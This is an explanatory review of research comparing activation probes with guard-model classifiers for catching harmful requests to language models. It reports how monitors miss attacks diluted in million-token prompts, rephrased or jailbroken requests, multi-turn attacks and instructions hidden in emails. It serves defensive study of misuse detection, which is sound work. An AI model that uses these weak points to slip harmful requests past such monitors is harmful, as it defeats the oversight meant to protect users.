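In *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), a plain probe scored on average 42.3 points above Qwen3Guard-4B and 29.4 above Llama Guard 3 (8B) on records of AI agents at work. But the probe had training data for this task, and the paper notes that released guards do not provide a matched-data comparison. Adding a more elaborate version of the probe to models that were already fully fine-tuned raised scores by only 2.3 and 1.2 points. Much of the plain probe's lead over the guards therefore probably came from its training data.

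Guard models detected more harmful prompts than simple probes in Llorente-Saguer's test of plain English requests. The better simple probe, on models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, detected 80% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. Llama Guard 3 detected 93%, and WildGuard, a guard model with seven billion parameters, detected 99.6%.

Part of that gap came from how Llorente-Saguer read the activations. The main test used raw prompts and took the highest value of each activation across all tokens. Putting the prompts into each model's chat format and reading only the last token's activations raised average recall to 91% on the four chat-tuned models, slightly below Llama Guard 3's recall. All the prompts were single, cleanly written requests, without the disguises that attackers use.

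Many of these comparisons report an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends heavily on how common harmful cases are in the test set. A detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.95 if half the cases are harmful, but only 0.15 if one in 10,000 is. F1 scores can rank detectors on one test set, but they do not predict how a detector would perform on live traffic.

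Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, used F1 to find out how much a probe gains from being larger. They attached three designs to Llama-3.2-3B, all of which combine every token and every layer. The simplest takes an average or maximum, the next learns how important each token and layer is, and the largest passes them through small attention networks. The team trained them on WildGuardMix, a large set of safe and unsafe prompts whose training part also produced WildGuard. They then tested them on prompts from the same collection and on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts:

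| Detector | Added parameters | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | 3,000 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Learned importance | 100,000 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Attention networks | 35 million | 88.6 | 72.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.9 | 70.8 |

The largest probe about matched WildGuard, a guard model with 200 times as many parameters. The simplest probe trailed by six points on familiar data and by more than 17 on ToxicChat. The largest probe adds about 70 million operations per token, assuming roughly two per parameter, which is far more than a linear probe needs but about a two-hundredth of WildGuard's computation. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried around 100 configurations per dataset to find their settings, which is practical only because the probes are so small.

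Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, removed more of the guards' disadvantage in training data by fine-tuning four guards on the training set of each of five benchmarks and training their own detector, also called ADTGuard, on the same data. The detector adds 15.6 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, selects four of the model's layers for every token and carries a summary from one token to the next. When judging complete answers, ADTGuard had an average F1 of 0.851 across the five benchmarks. Two eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard averaged 0.864 and 0.857, and Llama Guard 4, with twelve billion parameters, averaged 0.841.

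ADTGuard's design mattered more than its number of parameters. On one benchmark, a plain neural network of about the same size, applied to the same model's activations one token at a time, had an F1 of 87.3, compared with 93.7 for ADTGuard. These results therefore do not apply to linear probes.

A detector's score can depend more on the choice of test than on the detector's design. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes with 12.6 million parameters on Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 99% on WildJailbreak, a set of rewritten harmful and harmless requests, but 83% and 84% on two other benchmarks.

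Probes did less well against text classifiers when researchers changed the test prompts. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) trained probes on 15 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and trained text classifiers on the same examples. They then rephrased the test requests, added persuasive arguments or wrapped them in jailbreaks. Probes that read the end of the user's request did about as well as a classifier built on all-mpnet-base-v2, a model with about 110 million parameters that turns sentences into vectors.

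### When a probe may be the better choice

Joshua Engels, a co-author of Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini, thinks a language model is usually the better tool for a classification task, but lists some exceptions. A probe can be cheaper and faster when it reads activations that the model computes anyway. It may also help detect properties such as deception, or a model's awareness that someone is testing it, where the model's own statements may not be trustworthy. If the model has the necessary knowledge but nobody can find an instruction that brings it out, labelled examples can convey what the developer wants. Finally, a probe may help when a model has information about how confident it should be but reports it badly when asked.

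For detecting misuse, cost is the exception with the strongest evidence. Deception matters less because the harmful intent is the user's and the classifier is a different model from the one under attack.

The experiment with 32 added examples supports the point about instructions. McKenzie and colleagues got better results by prompting Llama-3.3-70B directly than by reading its activations with a probe trained on synthetic data. Once the probe had enough real examples, it did better than prompting. But developers can also fine-tune a language model on those examples, so the argument favours probes only over prompted classifiers.

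The point about confidence has less support. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes' scores were imperfectly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 did not reliably mean an even chance. The Peking University team's probes exceeded their target false-positive rates by more than the text classifiers did.

### The size of classifier that a probe can match

The four main studies used protected models of very different sizes, so it helps to express each classifier as a share of the model it protects:

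| Study | Protected model | The best probe beat | The best probe lost to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Largest Claude 3 Sonnet-family model | A classifier at 2% of its compute | A classifier at 9% |
| McKenzie and colleagues, by AUROC | Llama-3.3-70B | One-billion-parameter models (1.4%) | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B (11%) |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | A model a third the size of Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, narrowly (shares unpublished) |
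| *When Do Model Internals Help?*, by AUROC | Qwen2.5-32B | Neither classifier in the test | Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B (12%) |

A good simple probe is therefore roughly as accurate as a separate classifier with 2% to 10% of the protected model's parameters, or about 1.4 to 7 billion for a 70-billion-parameter model. This estimate applies when the probe uses the protected model's own activations, has training data as suitable as the classifier's and combines its token scores well. It also requires inputs of moderate length, because simple probes for Gemini failed on long ones.

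McKenzie and colleagues' results at a 1% false-positive rate suggest that probes match smaller language-model classifiers when the operator can tolerate very few false alarms. On reworded prompts, the classifiers they match may be far smaller. Larger probes, such as those of Meyoyan and Del Corro, can match guard models bigger than the model whose activations they read, at least on standard benchmarks.

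However, parameter count is a crude measure of a classifier's ability. *BELLS-O* (2026), which compares safety classifiers, found that the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, detected an average of 93% of harmful answers across eleven categories. The version with eight billion detected 95%, while Llama Guard 4, with twelve billion, detected only 70%. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, the two versions of Qwen3Guard scored 99% and 100%. Both ran in a strict mode that also flags borderline content, so an operator would need to check their false alarms before relying on either.

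A 0.6-billion-parameter guard model adds less than 1% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model. If the guard is accurate enough for the operator, replacing it with a probe would save at most that amount.

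## Why do simple probes fail on long inputs, and which designs do better?

Most of the comparisons so far used texts of no more than a few thousand tokens. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough to hold several code repositories, and a simple probe trained on short prompts can miss nearly every attack in a prompt that long. Kramár and colleagues measured this in January 2026, when they built probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Because training on long prompts took so much computation, they looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

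### Nine tests of the same probes

The training set was small. The paper lists 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The probes judged only the user's input. The team then tested them on four kinds of harmless input and five kinds of harmful input:

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 33,132 short, harmless prompts, all about coding |
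| Short look-alikes | Harmless security questions, such as how a well-known data breach happened |
| Multi-turn look-alikes | Synthetic conversations about security that never become harmful |
| Long harmless prompts | 812 ordinary coding requests padded with public code, averaging over 900,000 tokens |
| Short attacks | Harmful requests of under 10,000 tokens, labelled by security experts |
| Long attacks | Other harmful requests, padded with public code in the same way |
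| Multi-turn attacks | Synthetic conversations that become harmful after several turns |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks disguised with publicly available methods |
| Rewritten attacks | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised |

Rewriting an attack to disguise it can make the request harmless, so an automated grader checked that the answers to the rewritten attacks were still harmful.

The team set each probe's threshold on separate validation data, which contained no long prompts. For comparison, they prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro to classify the same inputs.

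Each long attack is a short harmful request surrounded by unrelated code, so the results are limited evidence of how well the designs detect harm spread thinly through a long text. The test set also seems small, since nearly all the published miss rates are multiples of 1/231, which suggests it had 231 prompts.

### How averaging hides a short attack

Suppose a linear probe gives every harmless token a score of −1 and every harmful token a score of +5, and flags a prompt if the average is above 0. If a prompt of n tokens contains 20 harmful ones, the average is

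(20 × 5 − (n − 20)) / n = 120/n − 1

The probe flags this prompt only if it is shorter than 120 tokens. The average score is −0.88 at 1,000 tokens and −0.99988 at a million, while a completely harmless prompt scores −1. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the averages of real harmless prompts differ from one another by much more than 0.0001.

The linear probe that averages its scores failed in this way on Gemini. It missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

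Averaging can also fail on much shorter inputs. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) hid personal data in half of a set of 2,048-token documents and trained probes on Qwen3.5-9B to find it. A probe that applied a small neural network to the average activation classified 72 of 100 test documents correctly, while one using Google DeepMind's MultiMax design, which takes maximum scores, classified all 100 correctly. The training and test documents were the same length, so unfamiliar length does not explain the errors. The two probes used different layers, though, so pooling may not explain the whole gap.

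*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares averages and maximums for a different task, detecting answers in which a model made things up. On Mistral-Nemo, the maximum's lead over the average in AUROC grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. On an eight-billion-parameter model, the lead stayed at about one point.

### Four designs that give a short attack more weight

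Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced the exponential moving average (EMA) probe, which keeps a running average of token scores. Each token counts half as much as the one after it, so the latest five tokens carry 97% of the weight. The verdict depends on the highest value the average reaches, and 20 harmful tokens in a row bring that value close to their own score, however long the prompt is.

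An attention probe averages the token scores with learned weights. In Google DeepMind's version, a small neural network turns the activations of token j into a vector y_j, and two learned vectors, q and v, give the token its importance q·y_j and its score v·y_j:

A = Σ_j e^(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_j e^(q·y_j)

The probe adds up ten such averages, one for each head.

Giving harmful tokens more weight delays the dilution but does not prevent it. Suppose the probe gives each harmful token 400 times as much weight as a harmless one. In a 1,000-token prompt, 20 harmful tokens then have 89% of the total weight, but in a million-token prompt they have only 0.8%. To have half of the weight in the longer prompt, each harmful token would need 50,000 times as much weight as a harmless one, and training on short prompts does not require such an extreme ratio.

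MultiMax drops the weighted average. Each head takes the highest score that any token reaches, and the probe adds up the results:

M = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Harmless tokens cannot dilute a maximum. They can raise it, though, if one of them happens to score highly.

The max-of-rolling-means attention probe is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest:

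R_t = Σ a_j (v·y_j) / Σ a_j, with a_j = e^(q·y_j) and j running from t − 9 to t

An attack's token scores are averaged only with others in the same window, so a longer prompt does not dilute them. Averaging also lowers a stray high score from a harmless token. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe, called the selected probe below, for their further experiments. It needs little memory to run as text arrives, because it stores only the last ten tokens' values and the highest average so far.

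The differences are easiest to see with the scores from the earlier example, −1 for harmless tokens and +5 for harmful ones:

| Pooling | 20 harmful tokens among 1,000 | 20 harmful tokens among 1,000,000 | One stray +5 among 1,000,000 harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.88 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Attention, with 400 times the weight on tokens scoring +5 | 4.35 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| EMA | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
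| Maximum, as in one MultiMax head | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Highest ten-token average | 5.00 | 5.00 | −0.40 |

With a threshold of 0, only the highest ten-token average gives the right answer in all three columns. But the last row weights all tokens in the window equally. If the stray token had 400 times the weight of its neighbours, its window would score 4.87 and the probe would raise a false alarm.

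### Results on million-token prompts

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
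| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |

The plain attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks. Testing on short attacks alone would not have revealed this problem, because the probe missed 10% of those, only slightly more than the selected probe did. It also flagged none of the long harmless prompts, so the table in Kramár and colleagues' paper shows it flagging too little on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues write the opposite, that attention probes flag too much on long inputs, and offer MultiMax as the remedy.

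Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe, reducing its miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%, so the design can handle long inputs.

The selected probe missed half as many long attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the test had 231 attack prompts, the probe missed 7 and Gemini missed 14, which could be due to chance. The probe wrongly flagged 10 of the 812 long harmless prompts, compared with 6 for Gemini. The two were therefore about equally good on long inputs, although the probe was not trained on any.

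### The price of taking a maximum

A detector that reacts to the single most suspicious token gets more chances to make a mistake as the text gets longer. If each harmless token has probability p of scoring above the threshold, a text of n tokens causes a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 63% for a million. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent, which they are not, but false alarms still become more common with length.

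MultiMax flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts with 10 heads and 82% with 20. Each head adds its own maximum to the total, and these maximums can rise but not fall as the text gets longer. An attention probe trained in the usual way flagged 44% when its weighted average was replaced with a maximum after training.

Some of these false alarms come from thresholds that suit short text. When the team put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms in a second analysis's choice of thresholds and training runs, the 20-head probe flagged 23% of long harmless prompts and missed 0.9% of long attacks. An operator could also use a higher threshold for longer prompts, but would need long harmless prompts to set it.

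He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found a related problem in much shorter exchanges, averaging about 3,000 tokens. Probes that rely on a few high-scoring tokens flagged harmless conversations containing technical terms from biology or chemistry. They instead train the probe on the average score of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. Neighbouring windows overlap, so a single extreme token can still raise all eight scores. They therefore add a training penalty when the suspicious windows in a harmless example have very uneven scores.

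In chemistry tests by He and colleagues with Llama-3.1-8B, Google DeepMind's rolling design had a log-space AUROC of 0.70. Anthropic's probe, which is trained on smoothed 16-token scores, reached 0.79. Averaging the top eight windows gave 0.81, and adding the penalty gave 0.82. The gain over Anthropic's method is within the variation between training runs on this model, but the designs ranked in the same order on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B. The probes still did worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms. He and colleagues suspect that sustained expert discussion produces activation patterns similar to those of malicious planning, in which case requiring more evidence from the same conversation would not solve the problem.

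On short texts, taking the maximum over all tokens may be the wrong choice. Sadhu and colleagues tested compliance with written rules on texts of at most 512 tokens. Using only the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the average over all tokens. The model's attention has already gathered information from earlier tokens into the last one, which may work well enough when there are only a few hundred tokens.

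*Speculative Probing* also relies on the model's attention to handle longer texts. Many recent models include a small extra module that predicts the next few tokens to speed up generation. Zhang and colleagues feed this module a learned vector in place of a real token. The module then attends to the whole text, and a linear probe classifies the result. With about 8,200 trained parameters, compared with 412,000 for MultiMax, this method also found all the hidden personal data in the 2,048-token documents. They did not test it on inputs close to a million tokens in that experiment.

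### Language-model classifiers also miss harm in long text

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, so replacing a probe with a language model does not by itself solve the problem of long inputs.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful texts inside harmless Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guard-model configurations at lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. Average recall fell by about 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs, while the share of harmless texts that the guards passed hardly changed. Recall fell from 66% to 15% for Llama Guard 3 and from 88% to 33% for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen in its strict mode. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B was the most robust, with recall falling from 84% to 69%.

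To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text. Recall then fell from 85% to 67%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when harmless text filled the space, so most of the loss came from dilution. In six of the guards, the final token, which the model uses to make its decision, gave the harmful passage three to five times less attention in the longest texts than in the shortest. The attention probe has much the same weakness.

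Splitting the text into pieces and checking each one separately restored much of the recall. Doing this with settings chosen for the length of the text improved the six guards' average result by 22% across five benchmarks. But if one flagged piece is enough to flag the whole text, the operator is again taking a maximum, and each additional piece can add false alarms.

### Conversations and disguised requests

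Better pooling did much less for multi-turn conversations and disguised attacks:

| Detector | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn look-alikes flagged | Short look-alikes flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 63.3% | 8.2% | 11.4% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 5.4% | 75.4% | 16.8% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 35.9% | 3.3% | 10.1% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
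| Selected probe | 26.3% | 11.5% | 6.7% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.4% | 14.8% | 25.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% | 19.7% | 14.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.9% | 13.1% | 6.7% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The selected probe missed more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks and over 40% of rewritten ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many of each, but it flagged more of the harmless look-alikes. The EMA probe missed the fewest attacks of both kinds, but it also flagged three quarters of the multi-turn look-alikes, so it was probably reacting to almost any extended discussion of security.

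The probes learned from only 41 multi-turn attacks, and more examples might help. A shortage of examples cannot explain the language models' errors, since nobody trained them for this task. Harmful and legitimate requests are also unusually similar in cybersecurity, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of their test labels are wrong. The multi-turn look-alike rates are all consistent with a set of only 61 conversations, of which the selected probe would have flagged 7 and Flash 12.

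The probes did better than the language models on known jailbreaks. The selected probe missed 2.4% of them and Flash missed 8.7%. The probes did not have this advantage on the rewritten attacks, so the results don't show that probes are harder to fool in general.

### How the weights decide the ranking

To rank the detectors, Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates on all the test sets into one weighted average:

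Error = Σ w_i e_i / Σ w_i

Here e_i is the detector's error rate on test set i. The weight w_i is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on look-alikes. A rise of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as a rise of ten points in the miss rate on one set of attacks.

These weights can be translated into a judgement about harm. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. For every attack there are then about 10,000 harmless requests, so a weight ratio of 50 to 5 treats one missed attack as being as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. In an earlier version of the analysis, the team gave misses a weight of 1, which makes a missed attack as bad as about 200 false alarms. They changed it because the resulting miss rates were extremely high. The paper gives results for both:

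| Detector | Error, misses weighted 5 | Error, misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Rolling attention probe, scored with MultiMax | 2.50% | 0.95% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Selected probe with 20 heads | 2.74% | 0.87% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 0.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 1.78% |
| Linear probe, average | 6.18% | 1.63% |

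These are the totals as printed, but applying the stated weights to the printed error rates gives different numbers. For example, Flash's total in the first column would be about 3.1% if long harmless prompts are counted as ordinary ones.

Flash and Pro beat every probe when misses have a weight of 5. When that weight is 1, the best probes narrowly beat Pro and clearly beat Flash. Flash catches more attacks than Pro but raises more false alarms on harmless inputs that resemble attacks.

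The probes also gain from being adjustable. A prompted Gemini model answers only yes or no, so its error rates stay the same however misses and false alarms are weighted. For the probes, the team chose a new threshold and training run for each weighting. With misses weighted 1, the selected probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 10% of long attacks instead of 3%, and 70% of rewritten attacks instead of 42%.

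Other rows show that a probe can have a low total and still miss most long attacks. With misses weighted 1, the plain attention probe ties with Pro even though it misses 92% of long attacks. The linear averaging probe has a lower total than Flash Lite but misses every long attack in the test. An operator worried about serious attacks would choose neither probe, so the separate error rates are more useful than the total.

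The paper's summaries are inconsistent. Kramár and colleagues write in the introduction that their best probes perform comparably to Flash and Pro and better than Flash Lite, which fits the first column. But in the February 2026 version they also write that the rolling attention probe scored with MultiMax "outperforms all LLMs". Flash and Pro both have lower errors than that probe when misses have a weight of 5, and Pro's error is still lower by a hundredth of a point when misses have a weight of 1. They also write in a figure caption that the probes perform better than language models, which is true only for some probes, language models and weights.

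### Training luck and automated design

Choosing the best of 100 training runs by validation error, instead of taking the median run, reduced test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, though typically by only 0.3. The choice of design mattered much more. The median run had a test error of 6.4% for the linear averaging probe and 2.7% for the selected design.

The run with the best validation results was not always the best on the test data. For the plain attention probe, the chosen run had a test error of 3.5%, but the best of the 100 runs had 1.8%, lower than Flash's 2.04%. The best run probably happened to work on long prompts, which the validation data did not include. Adding some long prompts to the validation data might therefore give part of the benefit of training on them at a much lower cost.

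The error bars are wide, and most of them overlap in the paper's main comparison of cost and error, so the ranking of Flash, Pro and the best probes is uncertain. The bars for probes show how much the result would change if the team trained another 100 runs and picked the best again, while those for language models reflect the limited number of test prompts. The advantage over simple probes is much more certain. When the team repeatedly resampled the training runs, the selected design beat both linear designs every time and the plain attention probe more than 99.6% of the time.

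The team ran its automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best-scoring versions. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve arrived at designs similar to MultiMax. The final design combines the highest and lowest values across all tokens, and its test error was 2.53%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. In the resampling test, the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's design 51% of the time, so the two are indistinguishable. AlphaEvolve had an advantage because the scores guiding its search included results on some long prompts.

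The more elaborate designs help little when the test texts resemble the training texts. Kramár and colleagues also trained their probes on Gemma 2 9B for ordinary tasks such as sorting news by topic. The plain attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, the same as AlphaEvolve's final design, and the rolling design had 0.979.

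## Do the detectors recognise harm or surface features of the text?

A detector can score well without recognising harm if the harmful and harmless examples in its test also differ in some simpler way. In an extreme case, Llorente-Saguer found that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a widely used collection, all end in a full stop, while the ordinary instructions in Alpaca, another collection, almost never do. A classifier that checks only the final punctuation separates the two with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training any probes, but differences in vocabulary and sentence form are harder to remove.

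### Trigger words and sentence patterns

McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to find where their probe for high-stakes conversations failed. In one, a user had gone through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and asked whether this was extremely wrong. The probe classified the prompt as high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when the team deleted "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the scores of serious requests, and ethical-sounding phrases such as "responsible money laundering" could mislead the probe. A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it came after a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary.

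The team had tried to prevent such errors. GPT-4o's first training examples relied too much on particular words to signal the stakes, so the team changed how it generated the examples and discarded those that a simple word-based classifier could easily label. Phrases such as "minor wound" still sometimes misled the probe in serious situations. These tests show what kinds of errors the probe makes, but not how often it makes them, or whether a language model would make the same ones.

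In a more controlled experiment, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025, *False Sense of Security*) trained each probe on at most 500 prompts from a harmful collection and 500 from a harmless one. The probes correctly classified over 98% of new prompts from the same collections. GPT-4o then made the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased them in a different form, the probes classified 83% to 100% of those tested as harmless, so the form of the request was enough to trigger most of the false alarms.

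A simple model that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original test, usually with over 95% accuracy. When Wang and colleagues prompted three of the protected models to classify the text themselves, the models caught at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and in HarmBench, a similar collection. Probes on the same models, trained on other collections, caught only 2% to 43%. However, the published results for the prompted models do not cover the harmless rewrites, which these models might also have misclassified.

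### Holding out a whole dataset

Researchers often pool several datasets, train on most of the examples and test on the rest. The test examples then come from the same sources as the training examples, and a probe can do well by recognising the source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material to hijack an AI agent. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so for those eleven the source alone determines the right answer. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's source from the model's activations 89% of the time.

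Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. The researcher trains the probe on all datasets except one, tests it on the omitted one, and repeats this for each dataset. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary testing and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across four models from three families, the difference was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on the safeguard dataset, but from 99.2% to 82.6% on the Enron emails. Those emails are all harmless, so the false positive rate on them rose from under 1% to over 17%.

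It is unclear how much of the drop comes from shortcuts. Removing the 14 dataset-dependent features that Fomin identified hardly changed the AUROC, and seven standard remedies did not close the gap. A held-out dataset may also contain an unfamiliar type of attack, which would lower the score of even a detector that used no shortcuts.

Fomin also compared the probe with two language-model classifiers:

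| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Hidden instructions caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, tested on held-out datasets | 64.7% | 59.5% | 53.1% | 3.7% |
| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |

Llama Guard did far better on direct harmful requests, which its developers trained it to detect, than on the other attacks. The comparison somewhat favours Llama Guard over the probe, because Fomin could not exclude the datasets from Llama Guard's training. The prompted model's results depended heavily on its prompt. In a separate test of four prompts, it caught 11% to 93% of hidden instructions, with false positive rates from 1.4% to 18.9%.

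Guard models can also do much worse on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on prompts from public collections and on 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 lost only 6.5 points. Developers may have trained some guards on the public prompts. But the new prompts were also harder, often presenting a harmful request as research or business, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the drop. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that guards from several families had learned superficial associations from unbalanced training labels, and that guards trained on more varied data were less affected.

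### Changing the rule

If a detector's verdict depends on why something is forbidden, the verdict should change when the rule does. Sadhu and colleagues tested this in August 2026, but for compliance with written rules, such as data-protection law, rather than for harmful use. Their main model, Llama-3.2-1B, is also very small.

Each text contained a rule and a description of a case. The probe's average AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule and 0.955 with no rule at all. Shuffling the rule's words or substituting a rule from another field also gave 0.955. Removing the case and leaving only the rule reduced the AUROC to 0.563. The probe's output therefore depended on the case and not on the rule. Deleting the rule also made almost no difference on four larger models, with three to eight billion parameters.

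This test has a weakness, because a case that sounds like a violation usually is one, and a detector can then be right without using the rule. The team therefore also built 200 groups of four texts, in which two rules and two cases combine so that neither determines the answer alone. A group might look like this:

| | Company kept the data for 30 days | Company kept the data for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
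| Rule: delete within 90 days | Complies | Violates |
| Rule: keep for at least 90 days | Violates | Complies |

A word-count model scored exactly 0.500 on these texts, as the design intended. The other fast detectors did little better:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Existing probes, on three models | 0.50–0.54 |
| Best probe retrained on these texts | 0.670 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 |
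| Latent Policy Guard, given the rule | 0.535 |
| Prompted language model, one-token answer | 0.507 |
| Same model, reasoning step by step | 0.849 |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard have fixed categories of harm and no input for a new rule, so they were bound to fail. The result for Latent Policy Guard is more surprising because its developers built it to apply whatever policy the operator supplies. In another test, it located the relevant clause over 90% of the time. Yet when the team replaced that clause with one permitting the same conduct, its verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases.

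Step-by-step reasoning clearly helped, but it used more computation than answering in one token. The team tried it on only 40 of the 200 groups, with one prompt.

A misuse detector usually applies the same list of prohibited content to every conversation, so ignoring the wording of a rule may do little harm. It matters more when an operator edits a prompted classifier's instruction and expects the verdicts to change immediately. These results suggest testing the classifier after such an edit on cases whose correct verdict has changed, especially if it answers without reasoning first.

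Sadhu and colleagues also tested how well a single probe transfers to new data by holding out each of eleven collections of safety and compliance texts in turn. The probe and a word-count model both had an average AUROC of 0.728, but they did well on different collections, so the probe was not simply counting words. On the main compliance collection, the probe scored 0.783 and the word-count model 0.523, while on legal questions the probe scored 0.549 and the word-count model 0.865.

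### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same subject

A request to analyse malware after a break-in uses much the same vocabulary as a request to adapt it for a new attack. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, July 2026) tested whether probes can tell such requests apart. Language models drafted pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmful and one legitimate, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand and kept 450.

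The probes ran on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Schwarz trained each on 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca, and set its threshold to catch about 95% of a further set of AdvBench prompts. The broad test combined other AdvBench prompts with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Schwarz then applied the same probes and thresholds to the main set of 70 pairs:

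| Test | AUROC | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and XSTest | 0.996–0.999 | 94–98% | 0–1.2% |
| 70 pairs on the same subjects | 0.701–0.860 | 94–100% | 69–99% |

The probes still gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a harmless request about one subject often scored higher than a harmful request about another, so no single threshold worked well. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was 23% to 33%. Other classifiers trained on the same 200 prompts flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

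Schwarz called the problem an "entanglement wall" and set criteria for identifying it in advance. Three of the five probes met all the criteria, and the other two gave mixed results.

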